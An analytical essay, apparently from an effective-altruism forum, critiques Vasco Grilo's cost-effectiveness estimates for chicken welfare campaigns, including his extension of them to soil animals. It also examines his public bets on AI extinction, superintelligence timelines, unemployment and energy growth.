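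Most of that ratio comes from the moral weight. Grilo gave chickens an 80% chance of mattering morally at all, then used a range that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser had guessed, in which a year of chicken life is worth between 0.00005 and 10 years of human life. Muehlhauser later reminded readers that the numbers were "extremely made up". The mean weight was 2.41, so a healthy year for a chicken counted for more than two healthy years for a person. The median was 0.0179, and comparing median results instead of means cuts the ratio from 11,600 to 39.

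Grilo defended using the mean by arguing that nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure the weight is below 1. He also warned that the campaigns might not actually be 10,000 times as good, because such estimates leave out many effects. Seventeen months later, in his war study, he rejected using the mean so that a few extreme curves would not determine the result.

### Years of chicken life per dollar

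The estimate of chicken-years affected per dollar comes from *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, by the researcher Saulius Šimčikas, which covers commitments that charities won from companies between 2005 and 2018. Grilo took its central figure of 41 chicken-years per dollar, with 54 for cage-free campaigns and 15 for broiler campaigns. This factor is the closest to a measurement, since charities record their spending and companies announce their commitments, but Šimčikas still gave subjective ranges throughout.

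In *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?*, Grilo (2023) used the figure of 15 without adjusting it and concluded that broiler campaigns were 1,790 times as cost-effective as the cheapest way to save a life among GiveWell's top charities. Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that starts new charities, objected that the comparison was uneven because GiveWell estimates what the next dollar will do, while Šimčikas had averaged over past campaigns. Savoie thought an extra dollar now did far less than an average dollar before 2018. He added that quick estimates nearly always shrink with more work. He would cut a weak estimate by more than a factor of ten, and perhaps by a factor of a thousand or more when comparing the work of different organisations.

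In the discussion, Šimčikas shared results from a more detailed estimate that he could not publish. Chicken welfare reforms had affected 65 chicken-years per dollar in 2019 and 2020, and about 2.5 times as many in 2016 to 2018. Savoie was therefore right that returns had fallen, but they had fallen from a higher level than the published study implied. Grilo broadly agreed with Savoie. He pointed out that 65 is 4.3 times the figure he had used, so his estimate would still be right if an extra dollar affected about a quarter as many chicken-years as the average dollar. At the time he had no estimate of that fraction.

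By May 2024, Grilo had a discount for additional money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of farmed animal work, which thought such money was about a fifth as cost-effective as Šimčikas's average. In *Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund might be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top*, Grilo (2024) therefore divided 41 chicken-years per dollar by 5 to get 8.2. The discount answers Savoie's objection about additional money, but it is one funder's judgement.

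### Pain and the welfare range

The rest of the calculation turns 8.2 chicken-years into DALYs, or years of healthy human life:

8.2 × 2.10 × 0.870 = 15.0 DALYs per dollar

The 0.870 is the share of their lives that people spend in good health. Most of the difficulty is in the 2.10, which is the welfare a broiler gains from better conditions, as a multiple of the average human's welfare over the same time.

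Grilo started from the Welfare Footprint Project's estimates of how long chickens spend in four grades of pain. Over its life of six or seven weeks, a conventional broiler endures about 30 seconds of excruciating pain, 50 hours of disabling pain, 334 hours of hurtful pain and 325 hours of annoying pain. A slower-growing bird endures 6 seconds of excruciating pain, 17 hours of disabling pain and 256 hours of hurtful pain. Grilo applied his own weights to these grades, treating hurtful pain as 10 times as bad as annoying pain, disabling pain as 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain.

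He then needed an animal's welfare range relative to a human's. The welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have per unit of time. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had estimated a chicken's welfare range at 0.332 times a human's, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.869. Grilo replaced the moral weight of 2.41 with this estimate, which explains most of the drop from 11,600 to 1,790.

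At 51 DALYs and about $5,000 per life saved, GiveWell's charities avert 0.00994 DALYs per dollar, which makes the campaigns 1,510 times as cost-effective. A month later, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* kept the 15 DALYs per dollar for the campaigns but gave the ratio as 1,440. Other changes largely offset the discount for additional money in the total. Grilo had switched from the 15 chicken-years of broiler campaigns to the 41 of all campaigns, and had adopted a lower figure for GiveWell. He had also applied a gain calculated for broilers to campaigns that mostly help hens, and acknowledged that a figure covering both would be better.

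Julian Jamison showed that the 2023 model's results depend heavily on the pain weights. If disabling pain is 10 times as bad as hurtful pain instead of 100 times, and nothing else changes, the model implies that conventional broilers have good lives, so a total utilitarian should want people to eat more of them. Another commenter thought the interval from 0.002 to 0.869 was too wide to be useful. Grilo answered that even at 0.002 the campaigns would be about ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's best charity, and guessed that there was less than a 10% chance that they were worse.

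That reply relies on Rethink Priorities' interval, which others did not accept at face value. Open Philanthropy said it used lower weights. Brobin (2026) argued in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that many people in effective altruism place too much confidence in these ranges.

### The November 2024 revision

In *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* (2024), Grilo calculated the cost-effectiveness of the two kinds of campaign separately and adopted the lower weight for disabling pain that Jamison had proposed.

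| Factor | Broiler campaigns | Cage-free campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken-years improved per dollar, after dividing by 5 | 3.00 | 10.8 |
| Welfare gained per chicken-year, in happy chicken-years | 2.11 | 1.36 |
| Welfare range | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| Adjustment for needing more birds | 0.795 | 0.94 |
| DALYs averted per dollar | 1.67 | 4.59 |
| Multiple of GiveWell's top charities | 168 | 462 |

The adjustment in the fourth row accounts for slower-growing broilers living longer before slaughter and cage-free hens laying fewer eggs. Grilo averaged guesses from ChatGPT and Claude for the egg adjustment.

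Conventional broilers still have bad lives in this version, despite the lower weight. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, the Welfare Footprint Project's research director, had told Grilo that the published times in pain left out 11 welfare problems for broilers and 17 for hens. He speculated that the times for conventional farms covered two-thirds of the pain, so he multiplied them by 1.5. He also stopped counting hours of serious pain as partly pleasant.

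On these inputs, excruciating pain accounts for about half of the broilers' gain, although the reform spares each bird less than 40 seconds of it. Grilo's weights imply that 0.864 seconds of such pain cancels a day of very happy life, compared with about 15 minutes under weights that Rethink Priorities had used. Grilo thought that 15 minutes of such pain a day would clearly make a healthy life bad. That is reasonable, but it does not show whether the right number is one second or five minutes.

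### Soil animals

In his 2023 post, Grilo noted that saving human lives might affect wild arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) far more than it affects people, through deforestation. He did not know whether the effect was good or bad, and still recommended chicken campaigns. In June 2025, he argued in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* that effects on these animals drive the impact of the vast majority of interventions. Nematodes are microscopic worms, and springtails are tiny wingless relatives of insects. The top layer of the world's soil holds about 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes.

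GiveWell's top charities save lives, and the people they save need food, which takes land to grow. Grilo estimated that a square metre of natural habitat holds 4.88 million soil animals, compared with about a million for farmland. If these animals' lives contain more suffering than pleasure, turning habitat into farmland prevents suffering. He calculated that a dollar to GiveWell's top charities would prevent 539 million years of soil animal life, compared with 57.7 million for a dollar to cage-free campaigns.

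To compare such different creatures, he needed welfare ranges for animals that Rethink Priorities had not covered. He used a power of the number of neurons:

welfare range = (neurons ÷ human neurons)^n

In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Grilo (2025) estimated an animal's welfare range by dividing its number of neurons by a human's and raising the result to an exponent n. Humans have 86 billion neurons, chickens 221 million and a typical soil nematode about 240. At n = 0 every animal has the same welfare range as a human, and at n = 1 the range is proportional to the number of neurons. An exponent of 0.188 best fits Rethink Priorities' estimates, explaining 79% of their variance on a logarithmic scale, but Grilo's best guess was 0.5. Adam Shriver had concluded in a report for Rethink Priorities that no straightforward evidence links neuron counts to the capacities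 that matter for welfare. Grilo acknowledged this but valued a simple formula that extends to any animal with neurons.

In August 2025, Grilo used that exponent in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal* to rank six ways of spending a dollar. The High Impact Philanthropy Fund, in the first row, supports work to reduce consumption of salt and sugary drinks.

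| Use of a dollar | Healthy human years gained, intended beneficiaries only | With soil animals |
|---|---|---|
| High Impact Philanthropy Fund | 0.148 | 70,600 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 0.0123 | 7,500 |
| Broiler campaigns | 0.255 | 4,600 |
| Buying beef | 0.00008 | 2,630 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 0.701 | 804 |
| Stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter | 20.6 | 20.6 |

In the new ranking, shrimp stunning falls from first to last, and GiveWell's charities overtake chicken campaigns. This ranking depends on Grilo's guess that a soil animal's life is a quarter as bad as a fully happy life is good. If nematodes have good lives instead, he wrote, everything in the table except shrimp stunning is harmful.

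Šimčikas replied that he did not care about nematodes. Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Institute doubted that ants or nematodes can suffer intensely, and objected to treating enough mild pain as equal to severe pain. Grilo accepted that these animals' suffering is much milder, but considered a billion animal-years at a billionth of the intensity equal to one animal-year at full intensity. This equivalence follows from his moral view, and someone who gives extra weight to severe suffering can reject it.

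A commenter called Kestrel suggested that welfare might require a minimum number of neurons, more than a nematode has. Grilo answered that some models have no such threshold, and those models will determine the expected value. Ryan Greenblatt had made almost the same argument about extinction from war, but Grilo resisted it there, so he has not applied the same rule to both subjects.

Grilo withdrew his recommendation of global health work on 3 November 2025 because he was now unsure both whether soil nematodes' lives are good or bad and whether farming increases their number. Several studies had left it unclear whether farmland holds fewer nematodes than natural habitat, and one had found more of them on managed land.

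Later that month, in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, Grilo (2025) noted that soil ants and termites outnumber farmed shrimp by 652,000 to one and attract much less funding, and he wanted research into their welfare. In the comments on *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, Henry Howard said he would not know how to begin answering such questions even with a billion dollars. Grilo suggested that Rethink Priorities could extend its welfare ranges to soil animals and some microorganisms. That would help with comparisons between species, but a welfare range does not show whether an animal's life is good or bad.

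### Uncertainty about chickens

In August 2025, Grilo considered exponents up to 1 plausible. He later widened the range to 2, which puts even the simpler comparison between chickens and people in doubt. The table below applies different exponents to his August figures and ignores soil animals.

| Exponent n | Chicken's welfare range | Cage-free campaigns as a multiple of GiveWell's top charities |
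|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,120 |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.0000066 | 0.007 |

The two are equal at an exponent of about 1.18. Ariel Simnegar expected animal work to have much larger direct effects than global health work, but Grilo replied that there was "huge uncertainty" and that GiveWell's charities might do far better than cage-free campaigns. Simnegar answered that the low exponents should dominate an average, and found exponents above 1 implausible. Grilo said he did not know how to check values between 0 and 2 and distrusted weights chosen on almost no evidence. He argued that averaging seven-year-olds' guesses at the exponent in the law of gravity would not bring anyone closer to the truth.

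Simnegar's average also depends on the unit, enough to change which intervention comes out ahead. With equal weight on the five rows and human welfare as the fixed unit, cage-free campaigns come out about 310 times as good as GiveWell's charities. With chicken welfare as the fixed unit, the same weights make GiveWell's charities about 27 times as good, because at n = 2 one person counts for some 150,000 chickens. Simnegar acknowledged this difficulty, known as the two envelopes problem, and thought there were good arguments for using human welfare. Grilo's neuron counts do not help to choose between the two units.

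In a later comment, Grilo said he preferred an exponent of 1. A chicken counts for about a twentieth as much with an exponent of 1 as with 0.5.

By 2026 Grilo no longer held to his old figures. When somebody cited animal welfare as about 1,000 times as cost-effective as helping the global poor, he explained that the figure came from Rethink Priorities' first welfare ranges and excluded soil invertebrates. He now had "little idea" whether chicken welfare reforms raise or lower welfare overall. He estimated that the Good Food Institute, whose work reduces farmland, has about a 51% chance of increasing animal welfare, and he favoured research to reduce the uncertainty.

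### Chickens and AI safety

Grilo has compared animal welfare with AI safety much less carefully than with global health. In his May 2024 post, he said he preferred the best animal work to projects like those the LTFF supports, but he gave no estimate for the fund. In a footnote, he put the annual risk of extinction from AI at 10^-6. A month later, he used a tenth of that for the annual risk of extinction from all causes.

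The 2023 post comes closest to a direct comparison. Grilo estimated that work on catastrophic risks reduces the risk by 3.95 × 10^-13 per dollar. With 8 billion people alive, that saves a life for $316, or 11 times as cheaply as GiveWell's cheapest charity. He estimated that broiler campaigns are 1,790 times as cost-effective as that charity, so they would be about 160 times as cost-effective as work on catastrophic risks if future generations did not count.

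Figures from Grilo's 2024 posts allow a comparison that includes them, although he does not make it himself. At 51 DALYs a life, 15 DALYs per dollar is 0.29 lives per dollar. When arguing against extinction work, Grilo used a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar. At that rate, AI safety does equally well if averting extinction secures about 1.4 × 10^12 lives, which is the scale s in the argument about where the saved probability goes. That is about 170 times the present population, or about 12,000 years of humanity at its present size and life expectancy.

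But Grilo must be assuming a far lower rate than 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, because at that rate $4.6 million would eliminate his entire ten-year extinction risk of 10^-6. The next table shows how many lives averting extinction would have to secure, at different costs, to match first the June 2024 figure of 15 DALYs per dollar and then the 0.036 DALYs per dollar that an exponent of 1 gives for cage-free campaigns.

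| Cost of removing the whole risk | Risk removed per dollar | Lives needed to match 15 DALYs | Lives needed to match 0.036 DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million | 2.17 × 10^-13 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 3.2 × 10^9 |
| $1 billion | 10^-15 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 7.0 × 10^11 |
| $1 trillion | 10^-18 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 7.0 × 10^14 |

Chicken welfare beats AI safety in every cell except the top right if averting extinction secures only the 8 billion people now alive, but AI safety wins in every cell if it secures even a tiny fraction of the 1.40 × 10^52 lives Grilo expects the future to hold. Revising the chicken estimate from 15 DALYs to 0.036 moves the threshold at which AI safety wins by a factor of about 400, which matters only if the value of averting extinction is near that threshold. That value depends on whether Grilo is right that the probability removed from extinction goes to short-lived worlds, and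 his work on animals provides no evidence on this.

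## Grilo's bets on AI

Some of Grilo's beliefs about AI, unlike his argument about the far future, imply predictions for the next few years, and since 2024 he has offered to bet on them. The bets are about whether AI will soon kill everyone, how soon it will surpass people at everything (its "timeline"), and how much it will soon change the economy.

| Other side | Event | Grilo's stake | Other side's stake | Break-even probability | Claim tested |
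|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Colbourn, June 2024 (agreed) | Human extinction by the end of 2027 | €10,000, paid in advance | €20,000 | 50% | Extinction |
| Anyone, January 2025 (offer) | Superintelligent AI by the end of 2028 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% | Timelines |
| David Manheim, May 2025 (agreed) | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 33% | Economic effects |
| Thomas Kwa, September 2025 (offer) | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2029 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% | Economic effects |
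| Thomas Kwa, September 2025 (offer) | World energy use grows by over 25% in a year before 2035 | $12,000 | $4,000 | 25% | Economic effects |

The break-even probability is how likely the event must be for the other side to neither gain nor lose on average, ignoring interest and the risk of non-payment.

### The bet with Greg Colbourn

Colbourn told Grilo that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. In a bet on the end of the world, the pessimist has to be paid first because nobody could collect afterwards. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 adjusted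 for US inflation since April 2024.

Grilo could have kept the €10,000 in a global share fund. At 5% a year after inflation, it would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or 1.20, by January 2028. The bet doubles the money if Colbourn pays in full, so Grilo needed to receive 1.20/2, or 60%, of the payment to match the fund. He expected to receive 90%, a gain of €8,000 over what he had paid. On his chicken welfare figures at the time, that gain was worth as much as saving 2,570 human lives, though he no longer relies on those figures.

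This calculation hardly depends on the risk of extinction. Extinction would wipe out the share fund along with the debt, so the bet beats investing if Grilo can expect at least 60% of the payment in a world that survives. The bet can also beat donating the €10,000 at once. Someone who gave extinction a 30% chance and expected 90% of the payment otherwise would get back €12,600 on average. One commenter who was worried about AI offered to take the same side as Grilo.

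By Colbourn's estimate, he has about a 50% chance of losing €20,000 later, so his average loss roughly equals the €10,000 PauseAI gains now. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, which implies a small net loss on average. If the chance of extinction by then were 40%, for example, Colbourn would pay an average of €12,000 for a €10,000 donation. He would have preferred a period of five years, but accepted the earlier date so that the bet would go ahead. He thought €10,000 would do far more for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 in 2028, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

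Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years. If the world ended, Colbourn would not have to repay a loan or a bet, so a belief in doom is no reason to prefer the bet. The bet's terms are equivalent to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and could get only crypto-backed loans, at about 10% interest that might rise above 15%. But even at 15% he would have owed about €16,700, and the debt would not have risen with inflation. Stein-Perlman also thought other people would have offered Colbourn better terms. Several commenters volunteered to bet against Colbourn, one for up to six figures.

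Colbourn bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger, which he described as "putting my money where my mouth is". He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger, and said he was willing to bet up to $250,000. A loan would have attracted much less attention. But another commenter complained that when people accept poor odds for publicity, their bets reveal less about what they believe. The criticism is fair, since Colbourn's acceptance is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

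A commenter called Sasha worried that Colbourn might not pay, because someone who still thought in January 2028 that the world was almost doomed would have a reason to default and spend the money on preventing doom. Colbourn replied that this kind of short-term thinking had put the world in danger, and that he valued his reputation more than the money at stake. He had looked for firmer guarantees, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that courts would not enforce a contract using his house as security. Grilo expected the risk from AI to look much the same at the end of 2027 as in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more desperate and would pay. If AI looks much more dangerous by then, however, Colbourn will have more reason to default.

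### What survival would prove

Suppose Colbourn gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving until the end of 2027 and Grilo gave it nearly 100%. Grilo's probability is about twice Colbourn's, so by Bayes' rule, survival would about double the odds in favour of Grilo's view. Someone who had thought they were equally likely to be right should then favour Grilo by about two to one, and someone who had favoured Colbourn by nine to one should still favour him by about 4.5 to one.

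Survival is even weaker evidence against more typical worries about AI. The median answer in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders implies a risk of nearly 4% per decade if spread evenly, or about 1.4% over the length of the bet. Survival would shift the odds between that view and Grilo's by a factor of only 1.014, so winning the bet would add almost no support for his estimate of one in a million.

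The AI researcher Thomas Kwa suggested a better test of such tiny estimates in the comments on Grilo's later bet about unemployment. Kwa would stake $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo would eventually multiply his estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war by 50. If an estimate is sound, the chance of it rising that much is at most one in 50, because a higher chance would already justify a higher estimate. Kwa was not willing to stake more, presumably because Grilo would decide the result. The bet could expose overconfidence without anyone having to wait for a war, but Grilo pursued another of Kwa's suggestions instead.

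### The offer on superintelligence

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) offered anyone who expected AI to advance quickly an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028. The question resolves only if an AI can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, including professional sport and cooking, though it may design robots or other systems to do so.

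Grilo cited the Expert Survey on Progress in AI as evidence for longer timelines. The survey asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or all occupations. In a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. No expert gave a probability for either of these years, so Adamczewski inferred the probabilities from other answers. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress.

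Grilo said he had sought similar bets by messaging some prominent people worried about AI, without success. He thought the most likely explanation was that people "do not actually believe in short AI timelines". Commenters gave several other reasons for declining.

One commenter, Vojta, expected superintelligence to be bad. On that view, someone betting on its arrival would either win $10,000 but be dead, or survive and have to pay. Grilo had anticipated this problem and was willing to agree to a later deadline. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the new deadline, and Grilo has an 80% chance of paying if it does. If the person betting on superintelligence always pays after losing, their expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of the stake.

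More generally, if p is the chance of superintelligence by the deadline and q is the chance of a useful payment if it arrives, the other side gains only if p × q exceeds 1 − p. If q is 50%, p has to exceed 67%. If q is 10%, which would fit Colbourn's view of AGI, p has to exceed 91%. Grilo accepted that no deadline would suit someone pessimistic enough, and pointed to his bet with Colbourn as the alternative.

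Another commenter, OscarD, suggested that donations to AI safety might do more good now than after a win in 2029. Grilo answered that large funders should move money between years until it does as much good in each. OscarD doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to do that. Another commenter noticed that the Metaculus question measures the time between "weak AGI" and superintelligence, so a dispute over weak AGI could prevent the bet from resolving even if superintelligence arrived. Grilo replied that no money would change hands in that case and that higher stakes could make up for the risk.

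These reasons seriously weaken Grilo's inference. The offer suited only people who thought superintelligence was more likely than not by the end of 2028, or another date agreed with him, and who expected to collect and use the money afterwards. People can take fast progress seriously while giving much lower probabilities. For example, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Grilo invited to bet in January 2026, gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field by the end of that year.

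People do bet on rapid change when the odds suit them. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Their break-even probability is 20%, and the parties trust each other to pay, without escrow. The refusals Grilo received may mean that few people are confident of superintelligence by 2028, but they are poor evidence that people who expect it soon are insincere.

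### The bet with David Manheim

David Manheim, a superforecaster, agreed to bet with Grilo about the economy. On 8 May 2025, in the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Grilo repeated his offer to bet. Manheim replied that his median forecast for US unemployment in 2027 was above 6%, and that he would bet on it exceeding 8% at reasonable odds. Grilo proposed $10,000 against $5,000, and Manheim reduced the stakes to a fifth of that.

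They agreed the terms on 19 May, and Grilo announced them that September in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*. If the monthly rate averages more than 8% over 2027, Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. At the time, Grilo's choice was the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, because of its estimated effect on soil animals. At these odds, Grilo expects to gain if he has more than a two-thirds chance of winning, and Manheim if he has more than a one-third chance.

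Manheim made the bet only partly because he expected fast AI progress. He was also pessimistic about economic policy under President Trump and thought a recession was becoming more likely. He thought AI companies would probably displace workers if they kept doing well, and that the stock market would crash if they did badly, because their success was hiding the weakness of the rest of the economy. He considered the bet close to fair and wanted his unusual pessimism on record. The bet was also a hedge, because money would be worth more to him in a bad economy.

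Kwa sided with Grilo, arguing that unemployment would exceed 8% only if AI replaced people so quickly that they could not find other work even in an economic upswing. Kwa doubted that robotics would be ready in time and thought AI companies could afford to keep staff they no longer needed, but added that 2029 "could be a different story".

Dan Keys criticised the bet itself, arguing that bets inform other people mainly when both sides expect a large profit, so people should not accept nearly neutral odds just because betting on one's beliefs seems virtuous. Kwa agreed, and thought Manheim should have got odds of at least 3:1, since Grilo was willing to offer 2:1 even for 2029. Manheim said he would have been happy with better odds. Keys is right that the agreed odds reveal little. They show that Grilo put the chance of such high unemployment below one-third, as do many people who expect AI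 to transform the economy soon after 2027.

Grilo is now in a strong position. The official unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If it stayed at 4.0% in December and then rose by the same amount every month, it would have to rise by more than 0.6 percentage points a month for the 2027 average to exceed 8%, and would be above 11% by December 2027.

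But AI could be affecting jobs even if unemployment is low. The rate counts only people looking for work, and it fell in November because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Rainey does not attribute this to AI, and mentions AI investment as a reason manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs. But if AI did push people to stop looking for work, Grilo could win the bet even though AI was having the effect he doubted. Manheim could also win because of an ordinary recession.

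Fast AI progress might also leave most people in work. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) describes a survey in which economists were asked to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform top humans in research and coding and handle nearly all physical tasks. They still expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with about 61% now, and annual growth of only 3.5%. Schubert suspects they had not fully absorbed the assumption. If the economists are right, though, unemployment is a poor test of how fast AI is advancing.

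### The energy bet

Grilo offered Kwa the same 2:1 odds on unemployment in 2029, for $10,000 against $5,000. Kwa declined, having no strong view on unemployment or short timelines, but suggested other topics. One was whether world energy consumption had a more than 25% chance of growing by 25% in a single year before 2035. Kwa reported that the median AI expert gave this growth a 30% chance and the median superforecaster less than 1%.

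Grilo proposed to pay Kwa $12,000 if it happened and receive $4,000 if it did not, subject to a formal agreement later. Kwa's expected profit would be zero at a probability of 25%, and $800, payable in 2035, at the experts' 30%. Kwa expected to gain from the bet but declined, because financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely and a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion. Kwa was more open to a smaller bet at even odds with a deadline of 2045, and suggested that Grilo ask the forecaster Eli Lifland. Grilo then offered Lifland the same terms.

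This bet would have been a better test of explosive growth than the one with Manheim, because an ordinary recession could not trigger it. If energy use rose by 25% in a year, the odds would shift towards the experts by a factor of at least 30. If it did not, as Grilo expects, the odds would shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.4 (0.99/0.70), which is again weak evidence for his view.

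### AI as normal technology

When he announced the Manheim bet, Grilo wrote that he mostly thought about AI "as normal technology". The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compare their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

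Grilo's later offers suggest that he still holds something like this view. On 13 May 2026, he told Schubert that he remained open to bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines "or what they supposedly imply". Later that month, Buck Shlegeris declined to estimate how long it would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence under Metaculus's definitions, because the answer might depend on details of their wording. Grilo then asked him and Ryan Greenblatt whether they could see a bet against short timelines that would benefit both sides.

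Grilo also offered to bet $10,000 that the AI company Anthropic would not pay $3 billion for two prominent critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to endorse its latest model. The researcher Jan Kulveit had valued their endorsement of an AI company's efforts at billions of dollars, but said the bet made no sense because Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that current models will kill everyone. Another commenter pointed out that an endorsement would be worth much less if the company had visibly paid for it. Of the offers described here, only those to Colbourn and Manheim led to bets, and neither will settle before the end of 2027.

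Some people Grilo might bet against also do not expect fast AI progress. In June 2026, a commenter on *in praise of job destruction* who worried about AI concentrating wealth said, when discussing bets, that their timelines were long. They did not expect AI to displace more than about 20% of current jobs in developed countries within ten years, because that would require major advances in robotics.

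The evidence on what AI can do has changed a lot since Grilo called it normal technology. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, more than 16 times the best score 13 months earlier. Customers are also paying for AI on a large scale. A commenter on Schubert's post cited a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in early May 2026, after tripling in one quarter.

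Yarrow Bouchard, a sceptic in the same discussion, replied that narrow AI can make a lot of money and that a trend proves little without an explanation of why it will continue. This is a reasonable reply to the revenue figures alone, but the Remote Labor Index measures completed work directly. The index still covers only projects that people can do remotely, and a company may take years to reorganise around an agent that fails more than half the time. With unemployment at 4.0%, Grilo can still argue that adoption is slow, but he has much less reason to rely on experts' 2023 forecasts of what AI would be able to do.

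In December 2025, Jim Buhler asked Grilo how resilient his confidence in long AI timelines was. Buhler suggested that the less resilient it was, the more Grilo should favour work that also does good if AI advances quickly. For example, GiveWell's top charities help people much sooner than programmes that discourage unhealthy food.
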